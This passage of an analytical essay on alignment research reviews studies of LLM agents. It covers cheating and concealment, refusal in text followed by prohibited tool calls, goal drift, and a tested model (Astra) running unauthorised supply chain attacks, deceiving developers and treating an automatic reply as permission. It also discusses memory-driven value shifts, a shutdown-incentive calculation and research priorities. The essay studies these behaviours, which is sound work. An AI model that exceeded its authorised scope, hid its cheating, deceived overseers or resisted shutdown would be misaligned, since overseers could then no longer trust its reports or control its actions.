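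Readable reasoning helps only if it shows why the agent acted. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models often didn't reason about it in their written thoughts. AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When asked afterwards, models often failed to admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. So a person who finds nothing objectionable in an agent's plan can't conclude that the agent will stick to it.

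### Refusing is different from acting well

Most safety training for chatbots teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, call it a category error to apply this training to agents. The harm a chatbot does is in its text, so a model can learn to recognise it. Whether an agent's command to delete a folder is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which they argue isn't in the text the model sees. They conclude that developers can't train safe action into the weights and should instead limit what each agent is able to do.

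Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, gives examples in which the user asks for nothing harmful. A user whose disk is almost full asks an agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent should infer that it must not delete important files. Another user asks for a fire crew to be sent to a burning building, where refusing might be the most dangerous response. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 such tasks in which one LLM simulates the tools and another scores the agent for safety and helpfulness. All 19 open-weight models he tested did poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity when they should have gathered more information.

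Models can also refuse in words and act anyway. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the same prompts with and without tools. Violations rose from 0% in text-only mode to as much as 85% with tools, and some models declined a request in text while making a prohibited tool call. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because a model without tools can't carry out a prohibited action. But the models had refused the same prompts in text-only mode, so testing them only in conversation would have been misleading about what they would do with tools.

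These failures suggest that chat training alone is not enough, but training on agent tasks can help. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained small models to refuse harmful agent tasks. Refusals rose from 0% to 79.5% for Ministral 8B, and from 21.6% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Without this training, telling the models to refuse harmful requests raised Qwen's rate to 44.3% and made almost no difference to Ministral's, which suggests that such instructions work only if the model already has some relevant training.

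Plaut's own training covered the harder cases, where the agent should help but carefully. He ran 27 LLMs on the ToolEmu tasks, then showed four small models pairs of attempts at the same task and trained them to prefer the attempt with the better score. Some models trained for safety, some for helpfulness and some for safety and then helpfulness. He had expected helpfulness training to undo the safety training. To measure how much survived, he used

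(S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where each S is the safety score after one kind of training, and "both" means safety followed by helpfulness. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.0 and safety training alone gave 2.0, a model that went through both and scored 1.84 would have kept 84% of the gain. The actual average was 84%.

He also found that safety and helpfulness traded off along a fairly tight line, with one explaining 77% of the variation in the other. Training on both at once only moved a model to another point on the line. This is surprising because the training data included attempts that did well on both, usually by looking things up and then offering the user clear options. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn this strategy more easily. Even so, the experiment is a problem for Li and Zhao's strongest claim, because training for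 action, and not only for conversation, did put a good deal of safe behavior into the models' weights.

### Training an agent to get results

Developers usually train agents on harmless tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training affects safety. They trained models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them both harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows results before and after training.

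| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but the reasons seem to differ. Llama and Gemini refused far less often, so they had lost some of their safety training. Qwen refused more often on the web tasks, yet completed four times as many harmful ones as before. It had rarely refused before training, so it most likely failed at harmful tasks then because it was bad at tasks in general. This distinction makes little difference to the agent's user, but it matters for whether alignment transfers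 to the agent, because some models that look aligned in early tests may only be incompetent.

Hahm and colleagues also found that the model's safety training worked partly through the first words of its answers. When the original Llama refused a harmful web task, its answer always began with "I cannot." After agent training, the model was much more likely to open with words that began the task. Forcing the trained agent to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but also cut its success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. Automatically chosen opening phrases worked much better, raising refusals on web tasks by an average of 68.3% while reducing performance by 1.8%.

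Reinforcement learning can cause a similar failure. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) studied Qwen and Llama models that had learned by RL to answer questions with a search engine. Their safety training still led them to turn harmful requests into harmless searches, but when a simple trigger made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their searches fell by up to 68.6% compared with the models before RL. Adding a training penalty based on a pattern of internal activity associated with harmful searches restored the original level of safety without making the models less accurate.

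In both studies, whether the model refused depended heavily on how its response began. A chatbot's response usually begins with words to the user, so chat training has its effect there, but an agent's response may begin with a tool call. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL found a related split in a model that had learned to get reward by tricking the checks on its work. After chat-style safety training, the model behaved well in chats, but misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks.

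All the fixes described so far change the LLM's training or its prompts. This supports a modest version of the position Herd was asking about. Work on LLMs can cover a lot of what agents need, but only if it includes training and testing the LLMs as agents. A lab that has aligned its chatbot can't assume it has already covered what agents need.

### Keeping to a goal over a long run

Even if the chance of a bad action at each step is the same for an agent as for a chatbot, the agent takes many more steps. If the chance is ε per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad action in n steps is

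1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in 10,000, a ten-reply conversation goes wrong about 0.1% of the time, a run of 1,000 steps 9.5% of the time, and a run of 10,000 steps 63% of the time. However, the steps aren't independent, because the agent reads its earlier actions before choosing the next. It might notice a mistake and correct it, or treat the mistake as an example to follow.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Technical Report*. An LLM plays a portfolio manager at a fictional firm and must pursue a given goal, such as maximising profit, for 30 simulated quarters. News stories and emails from staff and investors pressure it to pursue a different goal, such as lowering carbon emissions, but never order it to change. The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent under no pressure invests correctly, minus the share that the pressured agent invests correctly.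 If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the goal was profit and the prompt only stated it, the four models drifted drastically, with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they scored 0.25 to 0.37. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal, reduced drift significantly for every model. With that prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but repeating vague ones isn't enough.

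The same study also tested agents that had to pursue a subgoal first. An agent might spend some quarters making money so that it could reduce emissions later, and then have to notice when to switch. All the models drifted more after spending longer on the subgoal. Some of this drift was inaction, as they didn't sell the stocks they had bought for the subgoal. Arike and colleagues see this as a possible early sign of "intrinsification", in which an AI starts to treat a means, such as money or power, as an end in itself.

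Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift under pressure in any model they tried except GPT-4o mini, the oldest. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, drifting as it went, and gave its whole transcript to a newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a long period pursuing a subgoal.

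Part of this is less worrying than it sounds, because many of the models put new money into the right stocks and failed only to sell the old ones. GPT-5 mini recovered fully once the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget. Results also varied a lot between a stock-trading simulation and one set in an emergency room. But the finding matters for companies that run many agents. Agents constantly take over each other's unfinished work, as OpenAI's did in the July attack on Hugging Face, so an aligned model may get most of its context from a misaligned one.

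An ordinary test of obedience would not have identified the models at risk of drifting either. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in its standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. The two GPT-5 models followed the standing instructions every time. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, but it drifted badly in other tests. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user but were better at resisting drift.

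### What frontier agents do when nobody has authorised it

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release involved an agent more like those that might take over than small models or simulated stock traders are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulated security tests in which the model could also reach simulated targets outside its assignment. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will trust and install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

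AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on outside targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

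This is hard to fit into Li and Zhao's account, in which the model lacks the information it needs. An earlier incident fits better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during an AISI test with live internet access, while looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. AISI had named the systems in scope but hadn't told the agents what they could do on the open internet. Clearer instructions might have prevented those actions. Astra attacked less often in the simulation when given clearer instructions, but it still did so occasionally.

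The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% probably exaggerates the difference in the two models' inclinations. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt it and have the skill to finish it. If Astra finished every attack it began and Sol finished about one in five, they would have attempted attacks equally often. Astra is certainly the better hacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a December test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra gained control in every completed run and Sol in none. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity in general from Astra, including deception that takes little technical skill.

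Two other reasons for caution are that AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, and that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI calls Astra a significant step forward in alignment. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or bypass controls.

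Both sets of results can be correct. A model can learn to respect limits in the situations its developers train and test for, and still break them in a scenario that AISI designed with earlier incidents in mind. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on LessWrong, makes a similar objection to drawing general conclusions about alignment from counts of problems in everyday tasks. The everyday results matter because most of what agents do is everyday work. Rare situations matter more for a takeover, though, because an agent needs to misbehave only when it has a real opportunity.

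OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, but shelved it after it had trouble with the company's own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what work it had done. It is reassuring that OpenAI caught this before release and held the model back because of it. But OpenAI had just announced a large improvement in exactly this respect, so an improvement in one model evidently doesn't guarantee that the next will keep it.

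### An agent that learns and thinks about its goals

In all these tests, the agent starts fresh and stops after hours or days. Herd worries most about agents that keep learning. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025), he argues that employers will want such agents because a person who can't form new memories is hard to employ. At the time, people still directed most of what agents' memory systems learned, and he thought agents were not yet competent enough to direct it themselves.

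He describes how memory could change an agent's goals without anyone noticing. Suppose developers have trained an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on some problem, it concludes that AI agents are a type of person, and it stores that conclusion along with useful facts about where to file reports. From then on, every call to the LLM may retrieve the new belief. The weights and the instruction are the same, but "harmless to people" now covers AI systems, and shutting one down might count as harm. Repeating the instruction at every step wouldn't help, because the agent would follow it under the new meaning.

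People change in the same way. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without acquiring any new values. Such a change is sometimes an improvement, and it might be in an AI too, but the system now running would differ from the one the developer tested before release.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* builds on Herd's argument, suggesting that an AI that schemes only occasionally at first might become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. Another Redwood post, written with Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal, suggests that a long series of modifications could make an AI misaligned even if developers check each one, provided the checks are fixed and unreliable.

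To address this, Herd proposes reviewing beliefs before the agent stores them, using the methods in *System 2 alignment*. But the most valuable things an agent learns are those that change what it does, and these are hard to distinguish from beliefs that change what its goals mean. A reviewer would have to recognize in advance that a seemingly minor remark about the word "person" could have the second effect.

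*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, which Herd published in September 2025, describes a further step using a hypothetical future agent, SuperClaude, that is thoroughly nice and about as clever as a focused human. A user asks it to evaluate a product. After sorting the reviews into real and fake, it asks itself why it did that and remembers that it was evaluating the product. It asks why again and finds that the user requested it. Normally it would stop there and hand over the result. But it has learned that work goes wrong when it doesn't understand the larger purpose of a subgoal, so it might ask once more why it does what users request.

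Its context doesn't contain an answer to that question. Its top-level goals exist only as tendencies in the weights, produced by several kinds of training that aren't entirely consistent. It might decide that its purpose is to be helpful as its makers intended, or that harmlessness comes first and requires forcing people to be safe. To choose, it might imagine how each goal would apply if it ran the world, which is far from any situation in its training. Herd thinks RL on long tasks doesn't obviously prevent this, because it teaches an agent to stick to whatever goal it has during a task, not to hold any particular goal permanently.

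Herd gives several reasons why this may never become a problem. A nice agent may choose nice goals, as nice people usually do. It may conclude that it isn't very goal-directed, or see no reason to question what it was trained to do. Developers may also notice the agent's reasoning in time, or get enough help from the agent to solve the problem before it arises. Herd doesn't claim to know which outcome is more likely, and he found no experiment that had tested the idea directly. The closest, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, tested only whether GPT-4-era models would move sensibly from a subgoal to the goal behind it.

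Better evidence would not be very hard to get. Herd suggests giving a current model an existing memory system, letting it form beliefs in a text-based world, and checking whether its values shift. The model wouldn't have to be good at its job for researchers to see this. He has also seen hints of such shifts in conversations with chatbots, some of which claim after a while to be conscious and to want to survive. These anecdotes are weak evidence, since a chatbot may only be playing along with the user.

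The result of such reflection could be permanent. An agent with several goals has to decide which comes first, and once it realises that it might change its mind later, it has a reason to prevent that. Herd used to hope that agents would do this early and lock in the goals their developers intended. He now thinks an agent would probably want to be sure which of its goals really mattered before making any of them permanent, which would involve the kind of reflection he worries about.

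## What do alignment researchers work on, and why do some choose other routes?

Herd and Biddulph went to the same conference and came away with opposite impressions of what alignment researchers focus on, but they were partly talking about different things. Biddulph thought most researchers expect LLM-based agents to be the main route to an AI that could take over. Herd replied that he also wanted to know why researchers who do expect this weren't working on "the agentic part". A researcher who works full-time on making chatbots refuse harmful requests may share that expectation and still be an example of what puzzled Herd.

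In June 2025, Byrnes guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He included nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government AI safety institutes. To check, he scrolled through the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, and passed 20 posts before he found one that neither dealt with LLMs nor assumed they would keep scaling. If 5% of posts were about something else, there would be a 36% chance of seeing 20 LLM posts in a row, and if 14% were, the chance would still be 5%. His result is therefore consistent with his guess, but also with a less uniform field.

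What people work on may also differ from what they expect. By 2023, Byrnes had noticed a "weird disconnect" in the field, which he described in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. When asked directly, some people gave a probability of 50% or more that takeover-capable AGI wouldn't resemble or involve LLMs, but everything else they said and did made sense only if LLMs were certain to lead to it. He offered a charitable explanation, that the LLM scenario is more urgent and easier to work on, and an uncharitable one, that these people didn't believe their own numbers. The charitable explanation may well be enough, since it is sensible to prepare for the case where preparation helps most. If so, we can't tell what researchers expect by counting projects.

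### Counting the field

The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post that lists 67 active technical AI safety organisations and estimates each one's size in full-time equivalents (FTEs), the equivalent number of full-time jobs. The total is 604 FTEs, with about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. Each organisation has one of 17 labels, which the table below combines into nine groups. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a network, and AI control means getting useful work from an AI safely even if it is misaligned.

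| Kind of work | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| LLM safety | 82 | 14% |
| AI control and monitoring of written reasoning | 15 | 2% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Agent foundations, other theory and provably safe AI | 13 | 2% |
| Brain-like AGI | 1 | 0.2% |
| Security, multi-agent work, forecasting and other | 52 | 9% |

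Byrnes is the one person working on brain-like AGI. Brain-like AGI, theory and reinforcement learning, the areas that aren't mainly about LLMs, add up to 43 FTEs, or 7%. Some of the reinforcement learning work may also concern LLMs, and without that area the total is 14 FTEs, or 2%. Byrnes's guess implies a figure below 5%, which is about right for what people worked on, whatever they believed.

The numbers are rough, intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The count lists all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability because that is Anthropic's label. One commenter noticed that each new version of the count had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be 50–100% too low.

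Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links by research agenda and lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic. It estimates that "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs, has over 500 FTEs "in some sense". Most of these people are on teams that train models at AI companies, and it is debatable whether they count as alignment researchers. Adding them to the 604, without allowing for overlap, lowers the share of work that isn't mainly about LLMs from 7% to about 4%. The review's reasoning for this agenda starts with the idea that LLMs don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI. Arb Research acknowledges that the review mostly covers problems that people can already write papers about, so it probably understates the amount of theory work.

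Neither count has a category for agents, so neither can settle the dispute between Herd and Biddulph. METR's 31 FTEs mostly measure what agents can do, and much of the work on AI control concerns agents. Arb Research lists one Anthropic paper on how agents might act as insider threats and another on whether a monitor can catch agents that sabotage their tasks. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 13 papers from that year on measuring autonomy and 34 on measuring capabilities in general. Researchers did some work on agents in 2025, but much of it tested the agents available then, whereas Herd was asking about agents that would learn and run for much longer.

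Official calls for research also start from present systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a May meeting, argues that safety research has to keep pace with AI. Its evidence includes a rise of over 400% in frontier model revenue in a year and safety incidents that now affect millions of users.

Campbell Hutcheson, another commenter on Herd's question, expected the field to turn to agents within about a year, as soon as there were agents to study. He was largely right, since most of the experiments on goal drift and safety training, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, came after he wrote. In *My research agenda and work* (June 2026), Herd wrote that he saw more explicit reasoning than three years earlier about how LLMs might turn into AI that could take over, but still less than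 he was comfortable with.

Most alignment researchers work on LLMs, so the common claim that most of them work on other routes is false. Herd made a narrower complaint, that few had prepared for what an LLM becomes once it can learn and act by itself for a long time. This was fair in early 2025 and is less fair now, though it still holds for agents with lasting memory, which researchers have hardly tested.

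### Doubting that LLMs will be enough

Byrnes works on another route because he expects the danger to come from brain-like AGI rather than LLM-based agents. According to *My AGI safety research* (2025), he has been preparing for that same threat since 2019, when he wrote about AGI safety as a hobby. He chose this route when GPT-2 was new, long before LLM-based agents were useful.

The classic reply dates from 2016, a year before the transformer, when Paul Christiano argued in "Prosaic AI alignment" that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AGI, which is AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He suggested that a large neural network might reproduce fast human thinking, and that simple additions such as memory, plus some form of reinforcement learning, might supply the rest. This describes today's agents fairly well. He thought nobody would know how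 to align such a system, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how. If AGI might be built this way, researchers could start working on how to align it immediately, without waiting for a discovery.

His argument depends only on prosaic AGI being plausible. Someone who gives LLMs a 20% chance of leading to AGI can accept it, so doubt about LLMs isn't by itself a good reason to avoid working on them. Byrnes grants that he could be wrong and says he doesn't want to discourage people from planning for LLMs that reach superintelligence. He told Liron Shapira that he has limited time and has to specialise. He feels the same way about people who work on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

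LLM-based agents and AI that learns like a brain are both plausible routes to takeover-capable AGI, so plausibility alone isn't enough to choose between them. Researchers who take both seriously also need to know how many people are already working on each.

### How much neglect is worth

Suppose the LLM route has a 60% chance of coming first and 1,000 researchers, while all other routes together have a 40% chance and 20 researchers. Suppose also that the risk is the same on both, and that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. A simple assumption is that the value of n people working on a route with probability p is p × ln(n), so that one more person adds about

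p / n.

This comes to 0.6/1,000, or 0.0006, for the LLM route and 0.4/20, or 0.02, for the other routes. The figure for the neglected routes is about 33 times higher, even though they are less likely. However, nobody knows what AI built by those routes will look like, so much of the early work on it may turn out to be useless. If only about 3% of that work proves usable, the two figures are equal.

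These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. Herd now gives the LLM route a 50–90% probability. Returns might also diminish more slowly, so that an extra person's value falls with the square root of the number of researchers. The table shows how the answer changes with Herd's upper figure, with slower diminishing returns, and with both.

| Case | Advantage of the neglected route | Early work that must prove usable |
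|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 33 to 1 | 3% |
| LLM route 90% likely | 5.6 to 1 | 18% |
| Value falls with the square root of n | 4.7 to 1 | 21% |
| Both changes | 0.8 to 1 | more than all of it |

Either change alone leaves the neglected route well ahead in the calculation, but making both puts it behind. In a very small field, the twenty-first researcher may also accomplish less than the formula implies, because they have few colleagues to check their work and few tools to build on.

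The share of early work that proves usable depends on whether researchers pick roughly the right design and whether what they learn still applies once the details are known. If the chance of picking the right design is 30% and a fifth of the work then still applies, 6% is usable, and the neglected route wins by 2 to 1 in the starting case, where 3% is enough to break even. Ryan Greenblatt says in his comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that he gives brain-like AGI less than a 50% chance even if something very different from an LLM comes first. But alignment work has carried over to a different kind of system before. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. Developers later used the same method to train LLMs to be helpful. This is a single success picked in hindsight, and both systems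 used deep learning, but it suggests that 3% would be easy to reach.

The weakest assumption is that the number of researchers on each route stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people work on the LLM route for five more years, or 5,000 researcher-years, and then LLMs visibly fall short. The other route produces AGI ten years later. Its 20 researchers contribute 300 researcher-years over the full 15 years, and if 500 LLM researchers join them for the last five, they add 2,500. Using these totals instead of headcounts reduces the neglected route's advantage from 33:1 to about 1.2:1. Byrnes would object that an obscure new algorithm might overtake LLMs while they are still improving, before anyone sees a reason to switch. If he's wrong, much of the neglect will disappear as researchers change routes.

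The same reasoning supports working on Herd's topic. Suppose that half of the danger on the LLM route comes from problems that appear only when agents keep learning and work by themselves, and that 50 of the 1,000 researchers study those problems. One more person studying them would add 0.3/50, or 0.006, which is ten times the average for the LLM route. One more person on the neglected route would add more, at 0.02, but only if at least 30% of the early work there proves usable. A researcher who wants a neglected topic can therefore find one within the LLM route.

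### Greater danger and less warning

Byrnes also thinks brain-like AGI is the more dangerous route. He expects it to be far more prone to scheming than LLMs, and he expects little chance to practise on weaker versions. By his account, developers may still be testing the new AI when it passes human ability, so it might never become a product. Tests would also be less reliable, because an AI that keeps learning could fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterwards. He concludes that plans for alignment and safe testing have to be ready while the new approach still looks irrelevant.

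He thinks such plans are possible because people can already study the brain. In his view, human brains run on reinforcement learning and planning, but most people aren't ruthless. He spent years trying to work out how the brain's reward system produces friendship, pride and the wish to be kind. In 2025 he turned to what reward would lead an AI to care about people in a similar way. If the new AI does learn like a brain, this kind of work could still apply despite many differences in detail, which is the best answer to the worry that nobody can prepare for an unknown design.

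But the value of the work depends on how much an extra researcher lowers the risk, so work on a more dangerous route isn't automatically more valuable. Cutting the chance of disaster from 90% to 89% is worth the same as cutting it from 30% to 29%, and if the problem on the more dangerous route is also harder, one person may achieve less there. If the new AI is as cheap to train as Byrnes expects, a good method would also have to reach whichever of many groups built it first.

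The lack of warning is a stronger argument, but it depends on his forecast of a sudden change. If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions would come first, researchers could test those, and people who had learned alignment research by working on LLMs could help.

The usual argument for working on LLMs is urgency. In 2025, Herd worried that waiting a year for better agents would waste between a third and a fifth of the time available, which implies that he thought there might be only three to five years left. He then called this unfair, since the same people would otherwise be aligning LLMs, which also helps. Urgency does favour the LLM route, since LLM-based agents account for 76% of the chance that a takeover-capable AI arrives within five years in the starting case of the earlier probability model. But with 0.76 and 0.24 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, the neglected route is still ahead by 16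 to 1, because urgency changes the probabilities by less than a factor of two, while the numbers of researchers differ by a factor of 50. Urgency is a stronger argument when combined with the point about switching, because some of the other work can be postponed, unlike work on LLMs.

Byrnes answers that 25 years isn't long either. People routinely plan that far ahead for retirement or infrastructure. If AGI were 25 years away, he would still think it much more likely to kill him than everything else combined.

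### Theory for any kind of AI

Some researchers try to avoid assuming any particular AI design. Those who work on agent foundations study idealised agents, hoping the results will apply to anything that pursues goals competently. *My research agenda and work* traces this approach to the assumption that nobody knows what the AI will look like, and experimental work to the assumption that it will resemble today's AI.

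Shutdown is a standard problem of this kind. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10, gets nothing if someone switches it off first, and would lose 1 by disabling the switch. If it knows that someone is about to use the switch, it gets 9 by disabling it and 0 by leaving it alone. The calculation is the same whether the agent is an LLM, a model of the cortex or a program that nobody has thought of, so theorists hope to find a general way of setting goals that removes the incentive to disable the switch.

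The calculation assumes that the agent has one fixed goal and acts to achieve it as fully as possible. Today's agents have many tendencies that aren't entirely consistent, and they sometimes forget what they were doing. The theory might still describe what they become after enough training, but that is also a prediction about AI. Theorists make fewer assumptions about how the network works, but stronger ones about how the agent chooses.

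Few people still work on agent foundations full-time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was once the largest group in the field, with about ten people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists that work as closed in 2024 and now counts five MIRI staff under advocacy. Researchers can also approach the general problems through LLMs, so these numbers understate the attention those problems get. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* matches 24 research agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify, but only six to the problem of AI that resists shutdown or correction.

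Herd wants researchers to take a third approach and predict the first dangerous AI in enough detail to find out how its alignment might fail. Such predictions allow much more specific work than general theory does, but that work loses much of its value if the predictions are wrong. Herd says his 2023 predictions were largely wrong about the speed and order of developments, though he was right that step-by-step reasoning would matter a great deal. This record supports keeping a few researchers on general theory, since even someone who had the general direction right misjudged what would come next.

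### Whether today's AIs are worth studying

Experiments on LLMs are useful for the long term only if their results carry over to takeover-capable AGI. In his December 2023 post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argued that they mostly don't. The traditional fear is of an AI something like a very capable person with alien values, able to model the world, plan in secret and deceive anyone who might interfere. Optimists had answered that nobody had found anything like this inside an LLM, and that training wouldn't produce it. Ruthenis agreed, but from this concluded that LLMs weren't on the way to AGI.

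He argued that the abilities to plan in secret and to found a new science come from the same kind of thinking. In his view, LLMs were safe because they lacked it, but this also kept them from being generally intelligent, so anyone who removed the limit on their abilities would remove the limit on their danger at the same time. He imagined a researcher who has correctly concluded that LLMs are safe and then makes what seems a small improvement to the design. The improvement breaks an assumption behind that conclusion, but the researcher still thinks of the system as an LLM with a minor change. The system learns to scheme, and nobody checks for scheming because everyone believes such systems are incapable of it.

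Greenblatt replied that an AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to be extremely useful. If AIs had human abilities but worked cheaply and a hundred times faster, they could do more alignment research in a year than people have ever done. He also thought there was about a 15% chance that LLM-based agents could automate research but couldn't plan anything complicated in a single pass through the network. Such agents would have to write their plans down, where people could read them. Another commenter thought this was much more likely than 15%. Developers prefer networks that do most of their calculation in parallel, because these are efficient to train, and such networks can't do many steps in a row without writing. The commenter could also imagine people who think almost entirely in inner speech and are excellent researchers, but who would be very bad at scheming if they had to do it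 without words.

A third commenter agreed that readable reasoning would be very valuable, but pointed out that developers weren't on course to get it by default. AISI's tests in 2026 support this, since models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. But cheating on a test takes much less planning than a takeover, so elaborate plots might still show up in writing.

Greenblatt also objected to the words "nearly no data". He accepted that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems. But researchers can also train a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, and test whether their methods detect or remove it. If a method fails on a weak model with a flaw they planted, they have little reason to trust it on a strong one. Ruthenis conceded that his title was probably overstated, but stood by his main point that people have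 little evidence for assuming that AGI will share the limits of LLMs.

The evidence from 2026 counts both for and against him. LLM-based agents have since invented identities to deceive developers, falsified records and organised an attack that nobody had asked for. These are crude forms of the behaviour he feared, so studying these agents is relevant in a way that studying a 2023 chatbot wasn't. But his warning about small improvements looks better than it did at the time. People still call these systems LLMs, but developers now train them with far more reinforcement learning on long tasks, so anyone who concluded in 2023 that LLMs don't scheme should not have assumed the same of the newer systems.

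The dispute also affects the value of working on a neglected route. Suppose 5% of each LLM researcher's work turns out to apply to the other route. The 1,000 LLM researchers then count as 50 extra people there, raising the total from 20 to 70. An extra person on the other route adds 0.4/70, or 0.0057. An extra LLM researcher adds 0.0006 on the LLM route plus 5% of 0.0057 on the other, or about 0.0009. The neglected route's advantage falls from 33:1 to just over 6:1. If Ruthenis is right that almost nothing carries over, it stays near 33:1. But researchers who prepare for an unknown AI have even less data, because they have no example of it to experiment on.

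### Fear of speeding up AI

Alignment researchers sometimes avoid a subject because they worry that their results would help people build dangerous AI sooner. Herd developed a theory of how the brain, which does most of its work in parallel, produces one thought after another. The theory is that the neurons representing a thought fatigue, and others representing a related thought then become active. He decided not to publish it because he didn't want to speed up AGI. He described it only in 2026, when he thought it would no longer make a difference because LLMs had overtaken brain-like approaches. Byrnes gave a similar reason in 2023 for not explaining why he doubts LLMs. He reasoned that spreading his ideas would be pointless if they were wrong and might bring AGI slightly closer if they were right.

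This fear can deter people from either route. An experiment on an agent with lasting memory needs an agent whose memory works, and companies would pay well for one. Herd accepts that much of his subject has this problem. He hopes that AIs with better judgement of their own thinking will help with alignment more than they speed up AI development, but he calls this tricky to aim for and isn't sure how hard anyone is trying. The usual defence of such work is that companies already spend enormous sums on agents, so one safety researcher hardly changes the pace.

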